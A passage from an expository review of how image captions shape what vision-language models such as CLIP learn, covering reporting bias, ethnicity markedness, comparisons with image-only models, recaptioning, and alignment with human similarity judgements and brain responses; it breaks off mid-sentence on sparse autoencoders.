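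Learning the typical colour of lemons is thus a different skill from identifying the colour of one lemon. A model can learn the typical colour from many captioned photos even if no caption states it, but this doesn't teach it which object in a new picture has which colour. Learning the typical colour can even mislead the model. CLIP picks "purple" partly because it associates lemons so strongly with yellow. Generative models make a different error for a similar reason when they report a dog's usual number of legs and overlook an extra one in the picture.

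### When describers mention ethnicity

Linguists call a word form marked if it has an extra element that the ordinary form lacks, such as the "-ess" in "lioness". The unmarked form, "lion", can refer to either sex. Social categories can work the same way if people name a minority but treat the majority as the default.

Van Miltenburg and colleagues compared English, Dutch and German captions for the same photos. Describers often used words such as "black", "dark-skinned", "Asian" or "Chinese" for people who were not white. In Dutch and German, they called someone white only to distinguish that person from someone of another ethnicity in the same photo. The English captions had just five exceptions. The researchers did not count words like "blonde", which can indirectly indicate that someone is white, as mentions of ethnicity.

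White people are the majority in all three countries, which fits the idea that describers leave out what they consider normal. Van Miltenburg and colleagues cite stronger evidence from describers elsewhere. English speakers called a woman in one photo "Asian", while Chinese speakers described her as "middle-aged". Japanese workers describing COCO's mostly Western photos wrote "foreign" or "overseas" so often that the researchers changed the instructions to stop them. What counts as normal seems to depend on who is describing the picture. In *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions*, Berger and Ponti (2024) found that the objects people mention also vary across 31 languages, with Japanese speakers mentioning clothing far more often than English speakers do.

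Some mentions of ethnicity don't reflect a default. Describers also mention it when people wear traditional clothes meant to show that they belong to a group, as with Scotsmen in kilts. Van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest that workers may also mention skin colour because there is little else in a photo to describe and they worry that a very general caption will be rejected.

### Which faces CLIP labels "a person"

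In *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) tested whether CLIP has a similar default. They used FairFace, a large set of face photos that crowd workers had sorted by appearance into seven racial or ethnic groups. CLIP scored how well each face matched "a photo of a person" and seven labels of the form "a photo of a Black person". If the plain label scored highest, the face counted as unmarked.

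Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, ran a similar test on the same version of CLIP, but compared the plain label only with the label for the face's own group. They used two sets of real photos, as well as computer-generated faces that look as similar as possible apart from race and gender, so lighting, pose or background is unlikely to explain the result. The table shows how often, in percent, CLIP scored the plain label higher.

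| | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and Caliskan, FairFace | 47.9 | at most 5.0 | under 1.5 |
| Hausladen and colleagues, generated faces | 51.2 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Hausladen and colleagues, FairFace | 54.1 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Hausladen and colleagues, UTKFace | 32.6 | 2.9 | 4.1 |

The racial difference is large in every set, but the gender difference is much less stable. Wolfe and Caliskan found that CLIP ranked the plain label above a gender label for 26.7% of men and 15.2% of women. Hausladen and colleagues found a difference in the same direction on UTKFace but in the opposite direction on the generated faces (2.9% of men and 6.6% of women). On FairFace, CLIP never ranked the plain label higher for any man or woman. Age had a clear effect in Wolfe and Caliskan's test, where CLIP ranked the plain label above one with an age range for 57.9% of people in their thirties, but for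 only 6.7% of those over 70 and under 1% of children under 10.

Hausladen and colleagues also found that, among the generated faces, similarity to the plain label was highest for Asian women and lowest for Black men. This contradicts the idea that "person" means "white person" to CLIP, because white faces should then have scored highest. The test of labels instead measures how much an ethnic label improves a caption's fit. Adding "Asian" improves it a lot for an Asian face, while adding "white" makes little difference for a white face. So a program that uses CLIP to label photos would mention ethnicity mostly for people who aren't white, but a search for "a person" wouldn't necessarily return white people first.

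### Omission or the make-up of the images

A word's default meaning can also come from the pictures themselves. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) used automatic labels, which can be wrong, to estimate who appears in an earlier LAION dataset. It labelled about 28% of the people as white, roughly four times as many as the next largest group, Black people. It labelled over half as unclear, so white people make up more than half of those with a definite label.

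To compare the two causes, suppose that the photos show 80 white and 20 Black people, which matches that ratio, and that describers mention ethnicity for 1% of the white people and 30% of the Black people. Both rates are invented. The captions without an ethnic label then describe 79.2 white and 14 Black people, so 85% of the people they describe are white. That share would be 80% if describers never mentioned ethnicity, and 59% if the mention rates stayed the same but the photos showed equal numbers of white and Black people. In this example, the mix of people in the photos therefore has more effect than the omissions on whom the plain word "person" describes.

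Omission has a stronger effect on the ethnic labels. The captions call a white person "white" 0.8 times and a Black person "Black" 6 times, even though there are four times as many white people. Few training examples therefore pair "white" with a face, and many of those may be confusing, because "white" in a caption often refers to a shirt or a wall. This would explain why "white" adds so little in the face tests. However, nobody outside OpenAI can check how often CLIP's own training captions mention ethnicity.

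The audit also labelled 42% of the people as men and 35% as women, and gives this as the reason CLIP models treat men as the default. The imbalance is fairly small, and the mixed results for gender make it hard to say how strong the default is.

Researchers have looked for similar defaults in image generators, which must give a person some appearance even when the prompt doesn't specify one. Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, found that Stable Diffusion's pictures of "a person" were most similar to its pictures of light-skinned Western men. They measured similarity partly with CLIP, which may have the same bias, but also compared pictures by eye. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) measured gender and skin-tone bias in Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5.

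Results from newer generators are harder to trace to captions because some systems rewrite the user's prompt before generating an image. A default in the image could therefore come from the rewriting as well as from the captions or the training images. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) studies the rewriting step by measuring how much more detail the rewriter adds when a prompt names a culture than when it names none.

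## Models trained with no captions, ordinary captions and detailed captions

A self-supervised vision model learns from images alone, so caption writers' habits can't limit what it learns. Comparing one with CLIP can show what captions add, as long as the two models differ in little else. Researchers can also keep the same images and change only the captions, which shows how much of what a model learns depends on the way people write them.

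### The same images with and without captions

*Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues, 2022) compared CLIP with SimCLR, the most similar image-only method. SimCLR makes two altered versions of each image by cropping, flipping, recolouring or blurring it, and learns to pick out the version that matches a given one from the rest of the batch. CLIP does much the same with a caption in place of the second version.

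The researchers gave CLIP and SimCLR the same images, the same type of image encoder and the same image alterations. When they limited the alterations to the resizing and cropping that CLIP normally uses, CLIP's average score fell by 10% and SimCLR's fell by half.

They then trained linear probes to recognise categories in 12 other datasets, including birds, cars, food and textures. The table gives the average accuracy in percent. Conceptual Captions contains web images with filtered alt text, and YFCC contains Flickr photos with the titles their owners gave them.

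| | COCO (about 120,000 images) | Conceptual Captions (100,000) | YFCC (100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, no captions | 56.0 | 55.9 | 55.5 |
| CLIP, one original caption | 57.5 | 53.1 | 34.7 |
| CLIP, one caption by BLIP | – | 53.7 | 54.8 |
| CLIP, five captions | 61.3 (human) | 57.8 (BLIP) | 58.8 (BLIP) |

CLIP did slightly better than SimCLR with COCO's careful captions and far worse with Flickr titles, so uninformative captions can be worse than none. Citing Grice, Santurkar and colleagues explain that people who post a photo rarely restate what it already shows. SimCLR scored about the same on all three datasets, and new captions from the captioning model BLIP raised CLIP's score on the same Flickr photos by 20 points, so the photos themselves weren't the problem. But BLIP had learned from many more captioned images, so its captions also brought in outside knowledge.

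More data made up for poor captions. CLIP overtook SimCLR at about 50,000 images from COCO, 200,000 from Conceptual Captions and 500,000 from YFCC. Beyond these sizes, extra images barely helped SimCLR. Santurkar and colleagues estimate that one image-caption pair from COCO is worth about two from Conceptual Captions or five from YFCC.

Another experiment tested omission directly, using captions generated from COCO's object labels. CLIP scored 59.2% when trained on captions that named every labelled object and 57.7% when they named a random selection. It scored 56.6% when the captions also switched at random between synonyms. Using five such captions per image raised this to 58.9%, probably because an object missing from one caption often appeared in another. Extra captions written by people may help less, since people's omissions aren't random.

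Five human captions per COCO image raised the score from 57.5% to 61.3%, while five machine paraphrases of a single caption raised it only to 58.9%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the different details people mention, although poor paraphrases could explain part of the gap.

These experiments used small models and at most 2 million images, so they are now mainly of historical interest. Linear probes test only the image encoder, so they don't show whether a concept is anchored.

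### Two billion images without text

A newer image-only method kept improving with more data. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on 2 billion captioned web images from the MetaCLIP collection. They trained other models, called Web-DINO, on the images alone, using the DINOv2 method. In this method, a "student" network receives part of an image and learns to match the output of a "teacher" network that receives the whole image. The teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's.

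Web-DINO has no text encoder, so the researchers joined each frozen image encoder to the language model Llama-3 8B and trained the combination to answer questions about pictures. They tested each combination on 16 benchmarks in four categories. The table gives average scores out of 100 for the smallest and largest encoders.

| | General | Knowledge | Text and charts | Vision-centric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
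| CLIP, 1 billion parameters | 72.3 | 46.2 | 36.5 | 54.2 |
| Web-DINO, 1 billion | 71.1 | 46.1 | 23.3 | 55.6 |
| CLIP, 7 billion | 73.0 | 48.1 | 35.3 | 55.4 |
| Web-DINO, 7 billion | 74.4 | 48.3 | 31.4 | 61.5 |
| Web-DINO, 7 billion, 8 billion images processed | 74.5 | 48.0 | 39.4 | 59.1 |

The small models were about equal except on text and charts, where CLIP led by 13 points. The large Web-DINO matched CLIP on general and knowledge questions and beat it on vision-centric ones. Web-DINO caught up on text and charts only after processing 8 billion images, counting repeats. An existing CLIP model that had processed 12.8 billion image-text pairs scored 37.3 on text and charts, so the extra training alone doesn't explain Web-DINO's result.

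The vision-centric category includes properties that caption writers often leave out. On a set of questions about counts and positions, the large Web-DINO scored 70.0% and the CLIP model of the same size scored 65.1%. The gap is modest, but it may mean that captions teach these properties poorly.

More surprisingly, a model trained without captions can learn to read text in images. Web images often contain writing, such as signs, labels and charts, and Fan and colleagues tested whether this was the source of the ability. They used a small vision-language model to select the images with any readable text (50.3% of the collection), and then only those with charts, tables or documents (1.3%). They trained a 2-billion-parameter Web-DINO on each selection, repeating images to keep the amount of training the same. Its score on text and charts rose from 26.8 with all the images to 33.2 with the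 first selection and 40.4 with the second. A CLIP model of the same size, trained on all the images and their captions, scored 36.1. The second selection lowered Web-DINO's general score by 2.1 points.

Web-DINO thus still relied partly on language. People had written the text inside these images, and MetaCLIP's makers had used captions to choose the images. More importantly, Llama-3 had already learned the words, and training on questions and answers connected them to the encoder. Web-DINO on its own can't find pictures that match "yellow" or any other word. The study shows that a model can learn useful visual features without captions, but something else still has to connect those features to words.

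Captions may help models most with telling similar things apart. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) compared CLIP with DINO, an earlier image-only method, after training both from scratch on the same images. CLIP scored 9.3 points higher at distinguishing similar categories, while the two were about equally robust to changes in the images. CLIP's embeddings were more sensitive to object category and written text, while DINO's were more sensitive to colour and style.

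### Pictures that CLIP confuses

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) used DINOv2, an image-only model, to find details that CLIP misses. They searched two image collections for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP's embeddings but below 0.6 in DINOv2's. They called these CLIP-blind pairs and wrote questions about the differences between the images, such as whether a dog faces left or right.

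The resulting benchmark, MMVP, has 150 pairs of images with one question per image. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly, so guessing would score 25%. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. Of the 2023 generative models tested, only GPT-4V and Gemini did better than guessing, and both scored far below people.

The researchers used GPT-4 to sort the differences into nine kinds. They then tested ten CLIP models on 15 pairs of images for each kind, and a model had to match the two images in each pair to their two captions. The table gives the highest score any model got on each kind, in percent.

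| Kind of difference | Best score |
|---|---|
| State or condition | 73.3 |
| Colour and appearance | 66.7 |
| Viewpoint | 53.3 |
| Physical structure | 46.7 |
| Count | 40.0 |
| Position | 33.3 |
| Direction an object faces | 26.7 |
| Presence of a particular feature | 26.7 |
| Text in the image | 26.7 |

Tong and colleagues conclude that larger models and more data helped only with the first two kinds. This roughly fits reporting bias, since writers mention colours far more readily than counts or positions. However, each pair counts for 6.7 percentage points, and two OpenAI models that differ mainly in image resolution scored 53.3% and 20.0% on colour. Three of the ten models also reached 53.3% on viewpoint, which is better than the conclusion suggests.

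The search covered only CLIP's mistakes, so it can't show that DINOv2 is the better vision model overall. *Data or Language Supervision* also found image pairs that are similar in DINO's embeddings but distinct in CLIP's. Two embeddings with a similarity of 0.95 still differ, so a probe might recover the seemingly missing detail, as probes did in the tests of binding. The largest Web-DINO later solved 48.0% of the pairs in MMVP, compared with 39.3% for the largest CLIP, but this comparison has a similar problem because DINOv2 was used to help choose the test.

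Tong and colleagues next added DINOv2's features to LLaVA, which uses a CLIP encoder. Blending the two encoders' outputs, with DINOv2 making up 75%, raised the MMVP score from 5.5% to 18.7% but lowered the score on a test of following instructions from 81.8 to 75.8. Placing the outputs side by side instead raised the MMVP score to 16.7% without harming instruction-following. The same method raised LLaVA-1.5's MMVP score only from 24.7% to 28.0%. LLaVA-1.5 also uses a CLIP encoder, so its much higher starting score suggests that other changes, including better training data, helped more than DINOv2 did.

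### Longer captions written by a model

Recaptioning keeps the training images and replaces their text. OpenAI used it for the image generator DALL-E 3, as Betker, Goh and colleagues (2023) describe in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*. They list what human captions usually leave out: the sink in a kitchen, the number and position of objects, ordinary colours and sizes, and any text in the picture.

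The researchers first trained a captioning model on web images and their text, using CLIP embeddings to represent the images. Its captions tended to leave out details, as the text it was trained on did. They then trained it further on a small set of long, thorough descriptions. One image showed a bathtub, and its alt text was an advertisement for a plumbing shop. The resulting model described the tub, its floor-standing design, three hanging lamps, a window and a potted plant.

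To measure the effect, they trained three image generators that differed only in their training captions. One used the original captions, and the other two used machine-written captions for 95% of images, short in one case and detailed in the other. By CLIP's similarity score, the two trained mostly on machine-written captions followed ordinary prompts slightly better than the one trained on original captions, and detailed prompts much better. The score is a weak measure of this because CLIP handles counts and positions poorly.

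OpenAI trained DALL-E 3 on 95% detailed and 5% original captions. On a test of whether objects have the colours specified in the prompt, it scored 81.1%, compared with 59.2% for DALL-E 2. But OpenAI had also made other improvements, so the gain can't all be attributed to the captions. Training on detailed captions made the model work better with long prompts, so OpenAI had GPT-4 expand users' short ones.

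*What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2024) recaptioned images for contrastive training. A version of LLaVA-1.5 with a newer language model wrote a new caption for each of the 1.3 billion images in the public dataset DataComp-1B. The new captions were nearly five times as long as the originals on average. GPT-4V rated a sample for fluency and accuracy on a scale of 1 to 5, giving the new captions 4.14 and the originals 3.71.

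They then trained CLIP models from scratch on different mixtures of old and new captions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Share of original captions | ImageNet | Right COCO caption ranked first | Right COCO image ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.7 | 57.3 | 37.7 |
| 80% | 69.2 | 61.5 | 42.2 |
| 50% | 67.2 | 61.9 | 42.7 |
| 10% | 58.4 | 60.9 | 40.5 |
| 0% | 36.0 | 53.0 | 34.1 |
| Both captions joined in one text | 43.3 | 57.8 | 35.6 |

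Training on a mixture of original and new captions made the model better at matching COCO's images and captions, but when it was trained with no original captions, its accuracy on ImageNet fell by almost half. One possible reason is that people's captions include names that the new descriptions lack. The original caption of one photo is "Western Kingbird", while the new one describes a small grey and yellow bird with a black beak. A model that sees only the new caption can learn what the bird looks like but not what it is called, and many of ImageNet's categories are species or breeds.

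Missing names can't be the whole explanation, because joining the two captions kept the names and still gave only 43.3%. A model trained only on long texts probably also handles ImageNet's short labels badly. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for video, where machine-written captions improved retrieval but lowered classification accuracy. Its developers blamed repetitive phrasing and had a language model rewrite the captions.

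Recaptioning also helped with binding. With 20% new captions, Li and colleagues' base-sized model rose from 57.1% to 66.4% on ARO's attribution test, without any swapped captions in its training. OpenAI's CLIP of the same size scored 62.6%, so part of the gain made up for a weak starting point. On a test with long descriptions of city scenes, the model ranked the right text first for 85.0% of images, up from 53.2%. GPT-4V wrote those descriptions, which probably favours a model trained on long captions from another AI model. Li and colleagues didn't test CLIP on counting, negation or spatial relations.

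### What the captioning model passes on

A captioning model trained on people's captions can repeat their omissions and add errors of its own. Kamath and colleagues found both problems in GPT-4's captions. OpenAI's first captioning model also left out details that people tend to omit, but a small set of thorough descriptions was enough to change this. A captioning model can therefore report more than most people do, provided that someone decides what it should report.

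A model trained on generated captions can pick up the captioning model's errors. Betker and colleagues write that DALL-E 3 is unreliable with phrases like "to the left of" and "underneath" because its captioning model was unreliable at stating positions. The captioning model also invented or omitted species names for drawings of plants and pictures of birds, and DALL-E 3 was unreliable at drawing particular species. Li and colleagues' captioning model uses a CLIP image encoder and LLaVA-1.5's training data, so it may well have similar weaknesses.

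How much a captioning model's mistakes harm the next model depends on whether they are random or follow a pattern. If a captioning model describes left and right correctly 80% of the time and its mistakes are random, correct captions outnumber wrong ones four to one, and a model trained on enough of them can still learn the difference. At 50%, the captions carry no information about left and right, however many there are. Mistakes that follow a pattern are even worse, because with more data the next model learns the pattern better. If a captioning model mentions a fork whenever an image contains a plate, the next model can learn to associate plates with the word "fork".

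*Symbal* (2026) introduces a method for finding false statements that tend to appear in captions of images with a particular visible feature. The method found such errors in ShareGPT4V, a widely used set of machine-written captions. The paper warns that models trained on these captions are likely to learn the same false links. Checking captions against the images may help. In *Entity-Faithful Repair of Synthetic Supervision for Zero-Shot Image Captioning* (2026), replacing the original text with a vision-language model's captions lowered performance, while finding and correcting missing objects and wrong details raised it.

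On balance, the objection is a good reason to mix machine-written captions with human ones, but not to avoid machine-written captions. In Li and colleagues' tests, models trained on the best mixtures beat models trained on the original captions at retrieval, so the added information outweighed the added errors, at least for the objects and attributes these tests cover. There is direct evidence that models learn the captions' errors about positions.

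### Captions combined with image-only training

Some newer encoders learn from captions and from images alone at the same time. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, trained their models on alt text with SigLIP's loss and added three kinds of task:

- A text-writing component learns to caption the image, to find the region that a phrase describes, and to describe a given region. Software marked the regions automatically, using phrases from the alt text and a fixed list of object categories.
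- In the last fifth of training, the encoder also learns to match a teacher's output for the whole image when it sees only a part, as in DINOv2.
- In the same stage, half of the image's patches are hidden, and the encoder learns to predict the teacher's vectors for them.

For a medium-sized model, ImageNet accuracy rose only from 82.2% with the original SigLIP to 83.2%. Results improved more on probes for more local information. The overlap between predicted and true object regions rose from 72.0% to 77.1% on one dataset, and the error in estimating depth fell by 14%.

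SigLIP 2 improved most at finding the object that a phrase describes. With a small additional network trained for this task, a large SigLIP 2 model scored 86.0%, compared with 67.3% for SigLIP. An earlier model that used the text-writing tasks without the image-only ones scored 88.3%, so most of this gain probably comes from the marked regions. SigLIP 2 still scored near chance on NegBench's COCO questions.

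*TIPSv2* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined image-only training with three kinds of caption for each picture. For a photo of a panda, the alt text is a jumble of words that includes "giant panda" and "china". A caption by the model PaliGemma mentions a panda bear lying on a branch, and one by Gemini adds the dangling legs and the greenery. The first version of TIPS gave each image two vectors for the whole image, one trained with alt text and one with machine-written captions. The model can therefore learn names from the alt text and arrangement from the machine-written captions, without one vector having to match both.

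Cao and colleagues also wanted words to match the right parts of an image. To test this, they compared each patch's vector with the vectors of category names and scored the overlap between the predicted and true regions from 0 to 100. The largest first-version model did badly, but a smaller model that had learned to copy its patch vectors did much better, scoring 33.5 on one dataset compared with the larger model's 11.4.

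The smaller model had learned from every patch, while the larger one had learned only from hidden patches, so nothing had directly trained its vectors for the visible ones. The researchers therefore included the visible patches in the image-only loss, which raised the largest model's score from 29.1 to 37.2 on one dataset and from 3.5 to 17.6 on another. This improved the link between words and image regions without changing the captions. However, these tests mostly cover things that people readily name, so it remains unclear whether the same change would help with counts or positions.

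## Do captions make a model's categories more like people's?

Captions name the main objects in a picture far more reliably than they state how many there are or where they are. A model that learns from captions might therefore sort objects into much the same categories as people, even if it can't count them. Psychologists study how people group things by showing them three objects and asking which one differs most from the other two. Researchers can run the same test on a vision model.

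### The odd-one-out task

Most of the human answers are about photos from THINGS, a collection that covers 1,854 kinds of object. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) describes a set of 4.70 million answers that 12,340 people gave about these photos. The task doesn't need a rating scale, which different people would use differently. But the makers of THINGS chose objects with common English names, so the task covers the kind of concept that captions describe best. It doesn't test counts, negation or position.

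In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) tested more than 70 vision models against an earlier set of 1.46 million answers from people who picked the odd one out of three images. For each trio, they found the two images whose embeddings had the highest cosine similarity and counted the third as the model's choice. A model's score is the percentage of trios for which its choice matched the person's.

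Suppose a model's embeddings record how food-like, round and yellow an object is. A lemon has the vector (1, 2, 2), a banana (1, 0, 2) and a tennis ball (0, 2, 2). These invented numbers give the similarities in the middle column.

| Pair | Cosine similarity | With "food" multiplied by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lemon and banana | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Lemon and tennis ball | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Banana and tennis ball | 0.63 | 0.39 |

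The model pairs the lemon with the tennis ball and picks the banana as the odd one out. If a person picks the tennis ball, the model gets this trio wrong. But its embeddings contain the information that lemons and bananas are food. If we multiply the first number in each embedding by 3, the model picks the tennis ball too.

Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore also scored each model after a linear transformation W that reweights and mixes the numbers in its embeddings. They modelled the probability that people group images i and j, leaving out k, as

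P(i and j together) = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / ( exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ) )

where Sᵢⱼ is the product of the transformed vectors Wxᵢ and Wxⱼ. They chose W to make the human answers as probable as possible, then tested it on objects that they had not used to choose it. As with other linear probes, the result shows what the embeddings contain, whatever weight the model itself gives it.

### Where image-text models stand

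Guessing would score 33.3%. People often disagree, so even a perfect model couldn't score 100%. The task's creators estimated the highest possible score at 67.2%, based on 1,000 trios with 25 answers each. The table gives some models' scores in percent.

| Model | Training data | Original embeddings | After the transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet with labels | 50.5 | 53.8 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet with labels | 51.0 | 56.1 |
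| SimCLR (ResNet-50) | ImageNet without labels | 47.3 | 56.4 |
| Barlow Twins (ResNet-50) | ImageNet without labels | 42.4 | 50.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 400 million image-text pairs | 46.7 | 60.6 |
| ViT-G/14 | About 3 billion labelled images | 53.9 | 61.2 |

CLIP's original embeddings agree with people less often than those of AlexNet, one of the oldest networks in the comparison. One possible reason is that CLIP's loss compares images only with texts, so nothing directly trains the similarity between two images. After the transformation, CLIP scores at least 4 points higher than the ImageNet models in the table. Its score is about 81% of the way from chance to the highest possible score, up from 39% before the transformation. CLIP's embeddings thus contain much of the information people use to group objects, but the similarities between its original embeddings don't reflect it well.

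Captions may not cause this advantage. ViT-G/14, which learned from category labels rather than captions, scored about 7 points higher than CLIP with the original embeddings and slightly higher after the transformation. Both models learned from very large and varied sets of images. Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that large, diverse datasets improve agreement with people, but they doubt that even larger datasets will close the remaining gap. The image-text models they tested had learned from between 400 million and 6.6 billion images, yet all scored around 60% to 61% after the transformation.

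Comparing ResNet-50 with SimCLR is better controlled, since both have the same architecture and learned from the same images. Labels raised the score of the original embeddings by almost 4 points but made no difference after the transformation. Labels are a much poorer form of language than captions, so this doesn't rule out a benefit from captions.

The training objective mattered more than the architecture or the number of parameters, neither of which had a consistent effect. Among image-only models with the same architecture, SimCLR and MoCo-v2, which learn by telling an image apart from other images (negative examples), scored about 47% to 48% with their original embeddings. Barlow Twins and SwAV, which don't use negative examples, scored about 42%. A model's accuracy on ImageNet hardly predicted how often it agreed with people (r = 0.10).

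### Which human categories the models miss

Muttenthaler and colleagues also checked which kinds of similarity the models capture. They used an earlier analysis that explains people's choices with 45 dimensions, such as how strongly an object is an animal, a food or a vehicle. The models captured the animal and food dimensions well, but did worse on those for sports equipment and royal objects.

A ball and a pair of skis look nothing alike, but both are used for sports, which a caption can mention. Image-text models did much better on the sports equipment dimension than models trained on ImageNet. But so did ViT-G/14, which wasn't trained on captions, so a model doesn't need them to learn the category. For vehicles, the original embeddings of image-text models were among the worst.

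### Judgements by models that answer in words

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave the same task to two language models. Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received the photos, while ChatGPT-3.5 received only the objects' names and short definitions. From about 4.7 million answers per model, the researchers derived 66 dimensions for each, to match the number earlier work found for people.

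Gemini had 42 dimensions that correlated at more than 0.4 with a human dimension, and ChatGPT had 31. Both models lacked the human dimensions for red, white and black, but Gemini had some for shape and arrangement, such as roundness and many small things close together. The models also tended to use narrower categories, such as vegetables or headwear.

Captions are a poor explanation for the missing colours, because colour words are fairly common in captions and the photos given to Gemini showed the colours. Gemini may have given colour little weight when it chose the odd one out, just as a person can see that two objects are both red and still group them by use. For ChatGPT, the reason could be that definitions of objects often don't mention colour. Du and colleagues found that more detailed descriptions of the individual images made a language model's choices more like people's.

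In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models with human ratings of about 4,442 words. Models trained only on text matched people on features that don't involve the senses or movement, but not on sensory and movement features, where models also trained on images did better.

A model's answers can also match human categories more closely than its image embeddings do. Du and colleagues measured how closely Qwen2-VL's similarities among 48 objects matched people's. The correlation was 0.70 for the model's answers and 0.42 for the embeddings from its image encoder. The language model probably accounts for much of the difference, since it had learned from ordinary text which things belong together. Human-like answers are therefore weak evidence that captions gave the image encoder human-like categories.

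### Training on human judgements

Researchers can also train a model directly on the human choices. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* notes that transforming embeddings to increase agreement with people can make the embeddings less useful for other tasks, and proposes a transformation designed to avoid this.

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* describes AligNet, a method that changes the model itself. The researchers first trained a "teacher" model on the THINGS judgements. It agreed with people on 61.7% of trios, out of an estimated maximum of 66.7%. They then used the teacher to generate as many artificial judgements about ImageNet photos as they needed, and trained other models to match them. These models' scores on THINGS rose by between 21% and 74% of their starting values.

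The method worked for models that had learned from captions, from labels and from images alone. The teacher's score is close to the 61% that Muttenthaler and colleagues had reached with a linear transformation. Some of the improvement probably came from giving more weight to information the models already had, as in the lemon example.

### Responses in the visual cortex

Brain recordings are another way to compare models with people. In a typical study, people look at photos in an fMRI scanner, which measures activity in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Researchers fit a linear regression that predicts each voxel's response from a model's embedding of the photo, then test the predictions on other photos. High-level visual cortex is most relevant here because it includes areas that respond mainly to faces, bodies or places.

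In 2023, Wang and colleagues found that CLIP predicted responses in these areas better than image-only models did. *Brain Mapping with Dense Features* (2024) reports a similar result, with CLIP and SigLIP ahead of the image-only model DINO. The models differ in more than captions, so these results don't establish that captions make a model's vision more like people's. CLIP learned from 400 million images, whereas many of the models it is compared with learned from the million or so in ImageNet.

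As an invented example, suppose CLIP's predictions have a correlation of 0.40 with the brain responses, and those of an image-only model trained on ImageNet have a correlation of 0.34. The gap is 0.06. If the same image-only method reaches 0.39 when trained on CLIP's images, then the images account for 0.05 of that gap and the captions for only 0.01.

Comparing models with the same architecture doesn't isolate the effect of captions, because their training images can still differ. *Language modulates vision* (2025) compares CLIP with a model trained on labels and one trained on images alone, all built on ResNet-50, but CLIP still has its own training images. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* also held the architecture fixed, and found that models trained on ImageNet predicted the responses of neurons better than those trained on CLIP's 400 million image-text pairs or on 3.5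 billion Instagram images. This is a useful counterexample to CLIP's advantage, though the images and the type of supervision probably changed together here too.

*SLIP* (2021) allows a fairer test because it used the same Flickr images to train some models on captions, some on the images alone and some on both. *The perceptual primacy of feeling* used nine of these models to predict how pictures make people feel. The image-only models did significantly worse, so captions helped even with the images held constant. But captions could help models predict ratings of feelings without helping them predict brain responses.

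For brain responses, the evidence for a special effect of captions is weaker. Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, cite earlier work showing that training data matter more than the training objective. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, compared networks with different architectures, tasks and training data, and found that the dimensions that best matched the brain were those the networks shared. Fewer than ten of these dimensions per network preserved most of its similarity to the brain. If networks learn these dimensions regardless of their training, they don't need captions to learn them.

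A controlled comparison tests only the captions that come with its images. Santurkar and colleagues found that Flickr titles can be worse than no captions. Even if language made no difference in such a comparison, better captions might still help.

### Captions alone as a model of vision

Bavaresco and colleagues used only descriptions of 906 COCO photos to predict brain responses recorded from eight people who had looked at the photos. Language models trained only on text turned the descriptions into embeddings. The best of these models predicted the responses almost as well as image models, including CLIP, did.

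For each photo, the researchers compared one COCO caption written by a person with captions by five vision-language models, and the COCO captions gave the least accurate predictions. In the areas that respond to places, for example, the estimated correlation was 0.32 with COCO captions and 0.36 with Molmo's, which were more than three times as long. Averaging the embeddings of all five COCO captions made the predictions about as accurate as those from a single machine-written caption. This fits the earlier finding that different people mention different details.

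Omission can't explain the whole difference, though. Captions by the model Phi-4 were as short as COCO's and contained about as much visual information, yet predicted the responses slightly better. Bavaresco and colleagues suspect that the crowd workers' less fluent writing also contributed.

These results complicate the argument about CLIP. If a sentence can predict activity in these areas, the activity must depend heavily on what kind of scene or object a photo shows, and a model can learn to recognise that from captions, labels or images alone. The embeddings of captions and images also accounted for less than half of the explainable variation in the pattern of brain similarities.

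Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that language helps. In *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, they trained networks to turn an image into a language model's embedding of its caption. These networks matched the brain better than many models trained on far more data. Captions may therefore teach human-like categories efficiently, even if a model can also learn them from enough images.

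### Neurons that respond to a photo, a drawing and a word

Similarity scores don't show how a model stores a category. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh and colleagues found that some individual neurons in CLIP's image encoder responded to a photo of a thing, a drawing of it and its written name. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) describes a more abstract feature in another CLIP encoder. The images that activated it most strongly looked very different from one another, but all seemed to relate to death or morbidity.

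The name "multimodal" is slightly misleading because the written word in these tests is part of an image. The neuron shows that the image encoder links a picture of a spider, say, with a picture of the word "spider", but not that the text encoder places the word near either picture. The image encoder could learn this link without captions, from images that contain both a thing and its name, just as Web-DINO learned to read without them.

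### Splitting CLIP's embeddings into concepts

A newer method looks for concepts in the embeddings that CLIP compares. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions and rebuilds each embedding x from a few of them:

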